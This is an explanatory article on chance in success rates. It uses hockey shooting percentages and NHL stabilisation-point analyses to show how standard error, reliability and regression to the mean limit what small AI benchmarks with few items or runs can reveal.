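# Regression to the mean in hockey shooting percentages and the reliability of small AI benchmarks

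## Shooting percentages, benchmark scores and chance

In ice hockey, a player's shooting percentage is the share of their shots on goal that become goals. An AI model's benchmark score is usually the share of test questions it answers correctly. People use both numbers for ranking. Both are successes divided by trials, and any such number reflects chance as well as ability. Players and models at the extremes of a ranking tend to be closer to the average when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. People in hockey have long discussed this effect, because a month of unusually successful shooting can look like a lasting improvement. It also matters for AI, because many well-known AI tests have only a few dozen questions.

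### What the two scores count

The NHL, North America's professional league, defines a shot on goal as a shot, tip or deflection that goes into the net, or would have gone in had the goalie not stopped it. Attempts that miss the net, hit the post or are blocked by a defender do not count. Shooting percentage is goals divided by shots on goal. David Pastrnak of the Boston Bruins led the league with 407 shots in 2022/23 and scored on 61 of them (15%), according to Hockey Response's *what does sog mean in hockey*. Connor McDavid of the Edmonton Oilers scored 64 goals on 352 shots (18.2%). Even the league leader took only about 400 shots in a season, and most players take far fewer.

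A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI models, with a rule for marking the answers. Each question or task is an item. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, uses "test item" in the same sense and notes that the number of items affects how much a test can detect. A run is one complete pass of a model over the benchmark. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run can give different answers and a different score. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score.

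Benchmarks vary a lot in length. The AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, is a popular source of problems. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a paper on evaluating models cheaply, lists 30 tasks for each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions, and between 30 and 53 for several similar contests. At his rate over an 82-game season, Pastrnak takes 30 shots in six games. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tests a reasoning model on the AIME and on longer sets of 500 and 675 problems.

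### True score and standard error

The true score, which nobody ever observes, is the success rate a player would have over an unlimited number of comparable shots, or a model over an unlimited number of comparable items.

The contents of the endless series are somewhat ambiguous for benchmarks. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on the exact questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The true score corresponds to generalized accuracy, which is what most leaderboard readers want, because they care about thirty competition problems almost entirely as a sample of mathematics. The choice matters because, as NIST points out, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized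 accuracy.

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed score and the true score. For trials that either succeed or fail, it takes only a few lines to derive. Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and call the true score $p$. A success lies $1-p$ above the average and happens with probability $p$. A failure lies $p$ below it and happens with probability $1-p$. The average squared distance is then $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent trials divides this variance by $n$, and taking the square root returns it to the units of the score:

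$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Regression to the mean* (Cauchois, 2019), a set of Stanford lecture notes on the mathematics of sport, uses this variance for basketball shots. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how well people answer questions with an AI's help, uses the same formula for the accuracy on each question. Tests that give partial credit need the measured spread of item scores instead of $p(1-p)$. *L2-Bench* (2026), which has 1,000 language-teaching tasks, uses this measured spread.

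Here are four cases, with the range that two standard errors either side of the true score would cover (roughly 95% of outcomes):

| Case | Trials | Standard error | In goals or correct answers | Two standard errors either side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% shooter | 50 shots | 4.2 points | 2.1 goals | 1.5% to 18.5% |
| 10% shooter | 200 shots | 2.1 points | 4.2 goals | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| 70% model | 30 items | 8.4 points | 2.5 answers | 53% to 87% |
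| 70% model | 500 items | 2.0 points | 10.2 answers | 66% to 74% |

A true 10% shooter should average 5 goals on 50 shots, but the exact binomial probabilities give an 11% chance of two goals or fewer and a 12% chance of eight or more. So nearly a quarter of 10% shooters would shoot either 4% or worse, or 16% or better, and 16% is higher than Pastrnak's shooting percentage that season. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has about a 16% chance of scoring 80% or higher on 30 items, and about the same chance of scoring 60% or lower.

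On a 30-item test, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so small leads mean very little. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training method for reasoning models, two AIME runs that differ only in random seed can score up to fifteen points apart, and a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

More trials reduce the standard error, but slowly. Because of the square root, halving it takes four times as many trials, and reducing the 70% model's from 8.4 points to 2.0 took nearly seventeen times as many items. People tend not to grasp the effect of sample size intuitively. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described asking 95 undergraduates whether a hospital with about 45 births a day or one with about 15 would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Fifty-three said the numbers would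 be about the same. The formula gives a standard error of 7.5 points for the large hospital and 12.9 for the small one, which works out to roughly 25 such days a year at the first and 55 at the second.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Neither is quite true of hockey shots, which come from different distances against different goalies. Benchmark items also differ in difficulty, but the formula still holds if they are a random sample of the kind of items being studied and the model attempts each one once.

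### Regression to the mean

If 100 forwards all have a true score of exactly 10% and each takes 50 shots, about 12 will finish at 16% or better. If those 12 each take another 50 shots, they will average about 10% as a group, because that is still their true score. Good luck raised the scores they were selected for, but on the second 50 shots some will have good luck and others bad. *Regressive research*, a paper on selecting participants in psychology experiments, makes the same point using a test that amounts to a coin toss. People selected on its results fall all the way back to the average.

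Real players differ in skill, so a group chosen for high shooting percentages contains more than its share of good shooters as well as lucky ones, and it falls only part of the way back toward the average. In *Percentage Luck in Hockey, Explained*, the hockey writer JFresh looked at more than 2,000 pairs of consecutive seasons by forwards, counting only play with five skaters on each side. In 2019–20, 37 players shot 15% or better. Based on the previous ten years, JFresh expected only about four of them to do it again. A regression line through the same kind of data predicted that Mika Zibanejad, who had shot 15.5%, would shoot 11.2% the next season, and that Joe Pavelski, who had shot 5.9%, would shoot 8.8%.

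Those two projections are enough to recover the line. Its slope is 0.25, and it predicts no change for a player at about 9.8%. On average, a forward is only about a quarter as far from that level a year later. Luck is surely a large part of this, since a true 10% shooter's percentage moves by about 4 points from luck alone over 50 shots. But players also age, get hurt and change linemates. Healy and Goldstein (1978) stress in *Regression to the mean* that anything that keeps two measurements from correlating perfectly produces regression, including real change in the individual.

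Regression to the mean appears whether we look forward or backward in time. Francis Galton, who first described it in the nineteenth century, had data on the heights of parents and their grown children. As Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recount in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, tall parents tended to have children shorter than themselves, and tall children also tended to have parents shorter than themselves. A force pulling the children's heights toward the average, which the phrase might suggest, could not explain this, because it would have to act on the previous generation too. Similarly, this season's best hockey shooters will on average have had lower shooting percentages last season.

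An example from Healy and Goldstein is, if anything, harder to reconcile with the idea of regression as a force. In it, a father is 180 cm tall in a population that averages 160 cm, and the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is 0.5, so the best guess for the son's height is 170 cm. If the forecaster then learns that the father belongs to a social class that averages 166 cm, the best guess becomes 173 cm, even though nothing about the son has changed.

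Tversky and Kahneman wrote that chance deviations are not corrected, "they are merely diluted," so it is the opposite mistake to think that a lucky player is due some bad luck. Suppose a true 10% shooter scores 10 goals on the first 50 shots, for 20%. The player should be expected to score 15 on the next 150, for a total of 25 out of 200, or 12.5%. That is still five more goals than a 10% shooter would be expected to score on 200 shots. To get back to exactly 10%, the player would have to score only 10 goals on those 150 shots, or 6.7%, and there is no reason to expect that.

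Mistaking regression to the mean for the effect of an action can do harm. Tversky and Kahneman describe experienced flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that praise hurts and criticism helps. But the landing after an unusually good or bad one is likely to be closer to the trainee's average, whatever the instructor says. A coach who benches a player in a slump, or a developer who rewrites a model's prompt after a bad run, can make the same mistake by crediting the change for the recovery.

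Leaderboards make the problem worse because readers look first at the most extreme score. The sports analytics lecture notes *Regression to the Mean* point out that if you sort players by any percentage without requiring a minimum number of attempts, the top of the table fills with players who did very well in tiny samples. Every model on a benchmark gets the same number of items, which removes that distortion, but the model in first place is still usually there partly because of luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

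### When a difference in scores shows a difference in ability

Standard errors help show whether a difference in scores reflects a difference in ability. McDavid's shooting percentage of 18.2% was 3.2 points higher than Pastrnak's 15%. Their standard errors were about 2.1 and 1.8 points. For two independent scores, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which here is 2.7 points. If the two players had identical true scores, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in four. A full season from two of the league's most prolific scorers is therefore not enough to show which of them converts shots better.

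The standard error can't settle such questions alone, though, because it says nothing about how far apart the true scores are likely to be. The lecture notes start from the informal equation "Performance = Talent + Luck". If luck is independent of talent, the variances add up: the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance due to chance. (Reliability, which measures how far a set of scores can be trusted, is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores.)

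Suppose twenty models take a 30-item benchmark, and each score has a standard error of 8.4 points. If the field is very mixed and the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 21.7, and the ranking will be mostly right except among close neighbours. If instead all twenty are strong models of the same generation, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 2 points, the observed standard deviation will be about 8.6. The leaderboard would then typically span some 32 points from top to bottom, while the true scores span only seven or eight. It would appear to show clear winners and losers, but nearly all the differences would be noise.

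Moving the close field to a 500-item benchmark reduces the variance due to chance from 70 to 4.2 squared points. But the variance of the true scores is only 4, so chance still accounts for about half of the variance in leaderboard scores. The 500-item test is therefore mediocre for the close field, even though 30 items were enough for the mixed field.

There is evidence from real benchmarks that this kind of ratio matters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) evaluated 465 language models on 30 benchmarks and compared the spread of scores between models with the fluctuation in a single model's score during training. The higher the ratio of spread to fluctuation on a benchmark, the more likely a ranking of small models was to hold for large ones. Fluctuation during training is a different source of noise from chance in which items are on the test, so the result doesn't directly confirm the binomial arithmetic.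 But in both cases, a benchmark's reliability depends on the size of the noise relative to the differences between models.

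## Why shooting percentage needs hundreds of shots

After 200 shots, a 10% shooter's percentage has a standard error of about 2 points. Most NHL forwards' true scores are within a few points of one another, so 2 points of luck is about as large as a typical difference in skill. Reliability expresses this comparison as a single number, which can be used to calculate how many shots it takes for luck and skill to contribute equally to the spread of observed percentages. Hockey analysts have estimated this shot count in several ways, with results ranging from about 200 to several thousand.

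### Reliability and the stabilisation point

Reliability is the ratio of true variance to observed variance. If real differences between forwards account for 30% of the variance in their shooting percentages and chance accounts for the rest, reliability is 0.3. *Meta-Analytics* (Franks, D'Amour and colleagues, 2016) calls this ratio discrimination and uses it to assess 70 basketball statistics and 40 hockey statistics. Chance accounted for over half of the variance in NBA players' three-point percentages within a season, probably because the players' true percentages differ so little.

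To see how reliability depends on the number of shots, suppose every player takes $n$ shots, and write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of their true scores. Luck adds a variance of $p(1-p)/n$ to the percentage of a player whose true score is $p$. Let $v$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over all the players. The two variances add, so the reliability $r$ is:

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v/n} = \frac{n}{n+M}, \qquad M = \frac{v}{\sigma^2}$$

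(The second form comes from multiplying the top and bottom by $n/\sigma^2$.) When $n$ equals $M$, the reliability is exactly one half, so $M$ is the stabilisation point. Despite the name, reliability keeps rising beyond that point, more and more slowly. It reaches 0.7 at 2.3 times $M$ shots, 0.8 at four times $M$, and 0.9 at nine times $M$.

Suppose forwards average 10%, so that $v$ is about 0.09. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, $M$ is about 56 shots. At 2 points it is 225, and at 1 point it is 900. Halving the spread of skill quadruples the number of shots needed, so even a small disagreement about how much players differ can greatly change the estimate. The formula also works for benchmark items. For the twenty closely matched AI models in the earlier example, which average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, $M$ would be about 525 items. For the mixed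 field, with a standard deviation of 20 points, it would be about 5.

Players take different numbers of shots, so Stanford's *STATS 50 Regression to the mean* gives each player a separate chance variance, which is the league-wide $p(1-p)$ divided by that player's attempts. A forward with 60 shots then has a lower reliability than one with 300, but the same $M$ applies to both.

The formula also predicts regression to the mean. If nothing about the players changes, a player's next shooting percentage will on average be $r$ times as far from the group average as the last one was. The fraction of the distance lost is $1-r$, which equals $M/(n+M)$. A post in the archives of Tango on Baseball applies this to a batter with a weighted on-base figure of .400 over 1,000 plate appearances, in a league that averages .300. With $M$ at 209, the expected regression is 209/1,209, or about 17% (the post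 has 16%). Hockey analysts often report their results as a percentage of regression, which can be converted back to $M$ with $M = n(1-r)/r$.

### Split halves and KR-21

Analysts can't observe true scores, so they have to estimate $M$ from the results. The simplest way is to split each player's shots into two halves, such as odd- and even-numbered shots, and correlate the two shooting percentages across players. Because a player's skill is the same in both halves but the luck is independent, the covariance between the halves is the variance of the true scores. Dividing it by the observed variance gives the reliability.

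The correlation between halves, $h$, is the reliability of only half the shots. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2h/(1+h)$, converts it to the reliability of the full record. If halves of 100 shots each correlate at 0.33, the full 200 shots have a reliability of about 0.5.

The choice of halves is arbitrary, and a different split gives a slightly different answer. The Kuder-Richardson 21 formula, or KR-21, avoids the choice. Kuder and Richardson published it in 1937 for school tests with right-or-wrong questions, but goals and saves work just as well. If every player takes $n$ shots, the average number of goals is $g$ and the variance of the players' goal totals is $s^2$, then

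$$\text{KR-21} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{g(n-g)}{n s^2}\right)$$

If every player had the same true score, luck alone would produce a variance in goals of $g(n-g)/n$, so the part in brackets is roughly the share of the variance that luck can't explain. The factor in front makes that share exact. The variance of goal totals is $g(n-g)/n + n(n-1)\sigma^2$, and substituting this into the formula gives $n^2\sigma^2/s^2$, the true variance in goals over $n$ shots divided by the observed variance. So KR-21 gives the reliability of all $n$ shots without the Spearman–Brown step.

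Suppose a group of forwards with 200 shots each average 20 goals, with a standard deviation of 6. The observed variance is 36, and luck alone would produce a variance of $20 \times 180/200 = 18$. KR-21 is then 0.50, so 200 shots is almost exactly the stabilisation point.

### The 223-shot analysis

In a December 2014 blog post cited by Franks and colleagues, an analyst estimated how many shots a forward must take before his shooting percentage stabilises. The analyst calculated KR-21, a measure of reliability, at a series of shot totals and set the threshold at 0.707 because 0.707 squared is 50%. A curve fitted to the results crossed that threshold at about 223 shots. Only 40 players, just over 6% of the league, took more than 223 shots in the 2013–14 season. By this method, even the shooting percentage of Alexander Ovechkin, who led the league with 386 shots, was about 65% talent and 35%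 luck.

Squaring the reliability is a mistake, because reliability is already a share of variance. It corresponds to the correlation between two observed samples. Squaring would be right for the correlation between observed scores and true scores, where it gives the share of variance in one that the other explains. At a reliability of 0.707, skill accounts for 71% of the variance. It accounts for half at a reliability of 0.5, which the reported figures pass just after 100 shots.

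The 0.7 target came from baseball, where Russell Carleton, writing as "Pizza Cutter", had popularised stabilisation points for batting statistics. According to FanGraphs' *Randomness, Stabilization, & Regression*, two other analysts, Tom Tango and Kincaid, later argued that the target should be 0.5. Kincaid reasoned that if each sample is half skill and half luck, only the skill half of one sample can explain anything, and it can explain only the skill half of the other. The squared correlation is then one quarter, so the correlation is one half.

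The second problem is with the shot counts, and the evidence for it is indirect. The analyst described a KR-21 test on ten shots as an estimate of reliability over five, as though KR-21 worked like a raw split-half correlation. The results also include entries for 212.5, 217.5 and 222.5 shots, which are half of 425, 435 and 445. It looks very much as if the analyst ran KR-21 on the larger totals and then divided those totals by two. If so, every shot count needs doubling, because KR-21 estimates the reliability of the full sample.

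The reported reliabilities reach 0.5 at about 103 shots, so doubling puts $M$ at about 205. The first mistake had made the threshold too high and the second had made it too low, and they nearly cancel. Here are nine of the sixteen rows, with two columns added:

| Shots listed | Reported reliability | Reported "talent" share | $M$ implied by the row, after doubling | Talent share at the listed number of shots if $M$ = 205 |
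| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.169 | 2.8% | 246 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.317 | 10.0% | 215 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.493 | 24.3% | 206 | 33% |
| 150 | 0.604 | 36.5% | 197 | 42% |
| 200 | 0.677 | 45.9% | 191 | 49% |
| 222.5 | 0.707 | 50.0% | 184 | 52% |
| 300 | 0.765 | 58.5% | 184 | 59% |
| 375 | 0.805 | 64.9% | 182 | 65% |
| 500 | 0.891 | 79.5% | 122 | 71% |

The implied $M$ should be the same in every row. It is fairly steady except in the last row, which after doubling would use forwards with 1,000 shots, and there can't have been many of those. The original talent shares are almost right between about 200 and 400 shots, including the 65% for Ovechkin, but much too low for small samples. The talent share is about 20% at 50 shots, twice what the analyst reported, and about 11% at 25 shots, instead of 3%. An $M$ of 205 around an average of 10% also implies that forwards' true scores have a standard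 deviation of 2.1 points, so roughly two-thirds of them would fall between 8% and 12%.

A FanGraphs analysis of on-base rates from the 2012 baseball season is a good check on both corrections. Subtracting the expected luck variance from the observed variance put the half-skill point in the low 300s of plate appearances. KR-21 reached 0.5 at the same point, with no need to halve the count. Raw split-half correlations reached 0.5 only at around 600, as expected when each half contains 300, and converting them with Spearman–Brown gave about 300. A raw split-half correlation of 0.7 would have required some 800 to 900 plate appearances, more than a batter gets in a season.

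### Other estimates for players

In October 2015, DTMAboutHeart and asmean again used KR-21 in *Expected goals are a better predictor of future scoring than Corsi, goals*, but only on five-on-five shots. They reported that shooting percentage "stabilized" at about 375 shots for forwards and 275 for defensemen, but didn't state the reliability threshold they used. If it was 0.5, 375 is $M$. If it was 0.707 again, $M$ would be about 155, or about 310 if they had also halved the counts. They then added 375 average shots to each forward's record, which is the right correction only if 375 is $M$.

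Defensemen score on a smaller share of their shots, and a lower average means less luck per shot. At 5%, the variance from luck on each shot, $p(1-p)$, is 0.0475, about half of what it is at 10%. Defensemen can therefore stabilise sooner even if their skill doesn't vary more.

The year-to-year projections by JFresh have a slope of 0.25, which puts $M$ at about three times the number of shots in a season, or about 300 for a forward who takes 100 five-on-five shots. Kierans (2021), in *Isolation of Latent Player Shooting Ability in the National Hockey League*, found an equivalent figure of about 162 for forwards. That figure is too low because Kierans fitted a curve to observed percentages, which contain luck as well as skill. All of these estimates could be consistent with a true value between 200 and 400.

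A much larger estimate comes from the blog Arctic Ice Hockey, which analysed even-strength shots over the five seasons to 2009–10. It counted only road games, because official scorers in some arenas record shot locations inaccurately, and it defined talent as the ability to score from a given spot on the ice compared with the rest of the league. Observed percentages had a standard deviation of 1.53 points around an average of 6.38%, while the estimated standard deviation of talent was 0.44 points. Dividing $0.0638 \times 0.9362$ by $0.0044^2$ gives an $M$ of about 3,100 shots, more than eight times Ovechkin's total for 2013–14.

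This is probably too high because of how the analyst found the 0.44. The analyst first assumed that talent varied as much as the observed percentages and estimated each player's ability on that basis. The spread of those estimates then became the new assumption about talent, and the analyst repeated the process until the spread stopped changing. But good estimates of ability from noisy data sit closer to the average than the true abilities do. Reusing their spread pulls the next round of estimates even closer to the average, so the process tends to underestimate how much talent varies.

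Under the original assumption, five seasons of scoring raised the estimate of Ilya Kovalchuk's ability from 6.38% to 10.63%, about 2.8 standard deviations above average. Under the final assumption, the estimate was seven or eight standard deviations above average, which the analyst admitted was "clearly not the right answer."

The analyst also noticed that the talent spread was 71% narrower than the observed spread, close to the 74% regression that Arctic Ice Hockey's *More on Goal-Scoring and True Talent* found by comparing players' shooting in odd- and even-numbered games. The resemblance is a coincidence, because reliability is a ratio of variances. It is therefore the square of 0.44/1.53, or 0.08, which corresponds to 92% regression. If the 74% is right and applies to the same observed spread, the talent spread would be 0.78 points and $M$ would be about 1,000, still several times the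 KR-21 estimates.

### Teams and PDO

Teams take many more shots than any player, but their shooting percentages are even harder to tell apart. *Loose Ends*, a 2011 series on the blog Objective NHL, covered six seasons between 2003–04 and 2009–10. The analyst drew two separate random samples of 40 games from each team's season, correlated the teams' shooting percentages in the two samples, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average reliability was 0.205 at even strength and 0.078 on the power play, when the opponent is a player short because of a penalty. Those figures put $M$ at about 155 games (nearly two full seasons) at even strength and 473 games (nearly six seasons) on the power play.

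The power-play figure is large mainly because teams take few power-play shots. If a team takes about 24 shots a game at even strength and six on the power play, the two estimates come to roughly 3,700 and 2,800 shots. Even the order of these estimates is uncertain. Leaving out 2009–10 raises the power-play reliability to 0.122, which cuts $M$ from 473 games to 288. The analyst also used the reliabilities to estimate the correlation between the two kinds of shooting talent and got 1.32, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Without 2009–10, the estimate was 0.91. Reliability estimates are noisy, especially with only 30 teams.

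PDO, the sum of a team's shooting percentage and its save percentage, is a rough gauge of luck used by fans and analysts. Every shot on goal is either a goal or a save, so the league average is always 100%, often written as 1000. In an example from JFresh, the 2015–16 Florida Panthers took about half of the shots at five-on-five but scored 56% of the goals, with a PDO of 102.1, and won their division. The next season they played only slightly worse, but their percentages fell, they lost more games than they won, and they fired their coach.

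According to Arctic Ice Hockey's *Advanced Metrics*, a team's PDO over its first 1,000 shots, for and against combined, regresses 87% over the rest of the season. A team at 1030 should expect 1004 from then on. This implies an $M$ of about 6,700 shots, the largest estimate here, partly because of how PDO is built. PDO adds two percentages, each based on only half of the shots, and their luck variances add too. For the same total number of shots, PDO therefore has about four times the luck variance of a single percentage. If shooting percentage alone had the same spread of true scores as PDO (about 0.7 points), its stabilisation point would be near 1,700.

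### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates differ in whom they compare and in what they treat as skill:

| Source | Group | What counts as skill | $M$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2014 analysis, corrected | Forwards | Anything that repeats, including where they shoot from | About 205 shots |
| JFresh | Forwards at five-on-five | Anything that lasts into the next season | About 300 shots, at 100 a season |
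| DTMAboutHeart and asmean | Forwards at five-on-five | Anything that repeats | 375 shots, if the threshold was 0.5 |
| Arctic Ice Hockey | Players at even strength | Scoring more often than others from the same spot | About 3,100 shots, probably too high |
| *Loose Ends* | Teams at even strength | The team's combined shooting | About 155 games, or 3,700 shots |
| Arctic Ice Hockey | Teams | Shooting and goaltending together | About 6,700 shots for and against |

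$M$ depends on the group because it has the variance of true scores in its denominator. The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* states that in baseball, a narrower spread in talent leads to more regression. Suppose twelve forwards, each drawn at random from a population with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, share a team's shots equally. Good and poor shooters partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the team averages is 2.1 divided by the square root of 12, or 0.6 points. The variance among teams is a twelfth of the variance among players, so $M$ rises from 205 shots to about 2,500. Real teams don't draw players at random, but this averaging accounts for most of the gap between the player and team estimates.

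Mixing different kinds of players has the opposite effect. When Kierans plotted the shooting percentages of all skaters together, the graph had two humps, with fitted averages of about 3.3% of shot attempts for defensemen and 8.0% for forwards. With twice as many forwards as defensemen, that gap alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, roughly as large as the spread of skill among forwards. Shooting percentage would appear to stabilise much sooner in the mixed group, but mostly because of the difference between forwards and defensemen, whose positions are already known. Franks and colleagues make the same point about rebounds and blocks in basketball. These are among the most reliable statistics across the league because they differ between tall and short players, but they are less useful to a team choosing between two centres.

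What counts as skill makes nearly as much difference. A player can raise a shooting percentage by beating the goalie more often from a given spot, or by shooting from better spots. Arctic Ice Hockey's *A Tale of Two Talents* divided the variance in forwards' shooting percentages into four parts:

- 24% came from a lasting ability to get to good shooting locations
- 3% came from temporary variation in those locations
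- 19% came from a lasting ability to score from a given location
- 54% came from temporary variation in scoring

If both abilities count as skill, 43% of the variance is repeatable. If only scoring from a given location counts, the repeatable share is 19 out of 73, or 26%. $M$ is more than twice as large under the second definition, even for the same players and shots.

Shot location is a very stable trait, with a regression of just 11% in the same analysis. An average shooter would have scored on 8.7% of Andrew Brunette's shots but only 4.5% of Ales Kotalik's. The figures for the identical twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin were 7.8% and 7.0%, though Daniel took almost twice as many shots. How often players shoot is even more stable. Arctic Ice Hockey found that shots per game regressed by only 1% between odd and even games, while goals per game regressed by 28%. It therefore takes far fewer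 games to identify players who score a lot of goals than players who convert chances well.

Whether shot location should count depends on the decision. Franks and colleagues distinguish between crediting a player for what happened, as in an end-of-season award, and deciding whether to acquire the player. Even luck can count toward an award, since the goals did go in. When a team is considering an acquisition, only what the player will bring to the new team matters, so the old linemates' passing is noise.

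More recent work also suggests that the pure finishing component is small. Noel (2025) reports in *Expected by Whom?* that two earlier attempts to add shooter skill to models that predict whether a shot will score improved the predictions barely or not at all. Noel used every five-on-five shot on goal from 2010 to 2022, gave recent shots more weight, and measured skill overall, by location and by situation. The predictions improved by at most 5%. Since the model also accounts for the goalie's skill, the shooter's contribution is presumably smaller. These results don't give a value for $M$, but they fit a narrow spread of finishing talent better than a wide one.

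### Players change

The derivation of $M$ assumes that a player's true score stays the same. Splitting a player's shots into odd and even nearly guarantees this, because both halves come from the same games, with the same linemates and injuries. A general manager wants to predict next season, when much of that will have changed.

Carleton came to see this as the main problem with stabilisation points. In Baseball Prospectus' *Baseball Therapy Reliably Stable You Keep Using That Word* (2017), Carleton explains that they were originally meant to set a minimum number of plate appearances for players in a retrospective study. Carleton saw "nothing magical about .70," but other writers then used the numbers to make forecasts. Strikeout rate, for example, reached a correlation of 0.70 at 60 plate appearances when Carleton interleaved the two samples. With consecutive blocks of 60, the correlation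 was only about 0.50, and reaching 0.70 took a little over 150 plate appearances.

That corresponds to a rise in $M$ from about 26 plate appearances to 60. An $M$ of 60 predicts a correlation of 0.70 at 140 plate appearances, close to what Carleton found. Carleton squared the two correlations, saw the result fall by half, and concluded that circumstances matter as much as the batter's talent. But squaring them is the same mistake as in the 223-shot analysis. The correlations are already shares of variance, so about 50% of the variance in strikeout rate over 60 plate appearances is lasting, 20% comes from the circumstances of that stretch, and 30% is chance.

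Within a season, the correlation barely fell as more time passed. Carleton took batters who had at least 480 plate appearances in a season and divided those appearances into eight blocks of 60. The first block correlated with each of the later ones at between 0.48 and 0.52. Gradual change could still matter over longer periods. An example in The Hardball Times has eleven imaginary hitters with true on-base percentages spread evenly from .300 to .350. Each hitter's true percentage changes at random every day, with a standard deviation of .001. These changes are too small to notice from one day to the next, but after 100 days they add up to a standard deviation of .010, compared with .016 for the original differences between the hitters.

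PDO seems to show the same effect. JFresh projected that the Minnesota Wild's PDO would fall from 101 in 2019–20 to about 100.2 the next season, a regression of 80%. If a team takes and faces a combined 3,300 or so five-on-five shots in a season of that length, an $M$ of 6,700 implies a regression of 67%. New players, new goalies and aging could easily account for the difference.

### An average for the group

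Even a correct stabilisation point is a poor guide to how long to wait before judging a particular player. *Revisiting Stats stabilization* (2015), a post from a basketball blog, argues this by comparing two kinds of shot. When the league averages 75% on free throws, an average shooter has about a 6% chance of making at least 160 of 200. For three-pointers, where the league averages 35%, the chance of making at least 80 of 200 is about 8%. Making 80 of the three-pointers is therefore nearly as strong evidence that a player is above average as making 160 of the free throws. Yet analysts had put the stabilisation point for three-pointers at 750 attempts, and the blogger expected the one for free throws to be about 100 or lower.

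The difference arises because players vary more in free-throw ability than in three-point ability. Many big men take free throws and miss a lot of them, while coaches soon stop poor three-point shooters from shooting threes. In the 2013–14 season, 43% of players had free-throw percentages outside the range that would contain 95% of average shooters, compared with 11% for three-pointers. The blogger proposed testing each player against the league average instead of using stabilisation points. Kyle Korver, one of the best three-point shooters in the league, stood out clearly after one season, with well under 750 attempts.

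That test is useful for spotting exceptional players, but it can't replace a measure of reliability. It gives the probability that an average shooter would get results as far from average as Josh Smith's poor ones, in either direction, which was about 0.1%. The blogger described this as the probability that Smith was really an average shooter. Calculating that probability requires knowing how common poor shooters are, which again depends on the spread of true scores.

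Raising the cut-off also changes the sample. A study that includes only players with 750 three-point attempts leaves out most of the bad shooters, since few coaches would let them take so many. The remaining players are more alike, so $M$ goes up. In the baseball data at FanGraphs, the average on-base rate rose from about .300 among batters with 60 plate appearances to about .340 among those with 500, mainly because pitchers and substitutes had dropped out. Two measures can also differ in reliability even when everyone has the same number of trials. In *Beyond Match Results* (2026), an analysis of professional tennis, two measures had nearly the same estimated luck variance, but one was less reliable on every playing surface because the real differences it measured were smaller.

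People also tend to cite stabilisation points when a player's results have changed dramatically. As Carleton noted at Baseball Prospectus, nobody writes an article to report that Mike Trout is playing as he always has. Much of a dramatic change may still be luck, even when the player has passed the threshold. If a forward shoots 18% over 205 shots in a league where forwards average 10%, the reliability is one half, and the best estimate of the forward's true score is 14%.

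## What makes a single AI benchmark score vary

Chance affects a benchmark score through which items end up on the test (item noise) and which answers the model gives on a particular run (run noise). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. Testers can separate the two because a model can attempt the same item repeatedly. By contrast, a hockey player never takes exactly the same shot twice, so it's hard to tell how much of a bad month came from difficult chances and how much from misses on easy ones.

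Run noise depends largely on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Reasoning models usually run at a fairly high temperature, and some large models give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Testers still often treat a model as if it always gave the same answer, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

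### The variance of an average over several runs

Suppose a model answers item $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. Its average over $K$ runs on that item has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/K$ around $p_i$. The success rates also differ from item to item, with variance $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$. The two variances add, and averaging over $n$ independently drawn items divides the total by $n$:

$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]/K}{n}$$

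Here $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all the items that could have been on the test. More runs shrink only the second term, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this split to work out how many runs are worth doing. With one run, the numerator equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average success rate, so the formula reduces to the one for hockey shots.

Imagine a large pool of problems. A model always solves half of them, solves a quarter of them half the time, and never solves the rest. Its true score is 62.5%. $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is 0.172 and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.0625, all of it from the problems the model sometimes solves. On 30 items from this pool, the noise is as follows:

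| Runs | Run noise | Item noise | Standard error for new questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.6 points | 7.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 4 | 2.3 points | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 16 | 1.1 points | 7.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |

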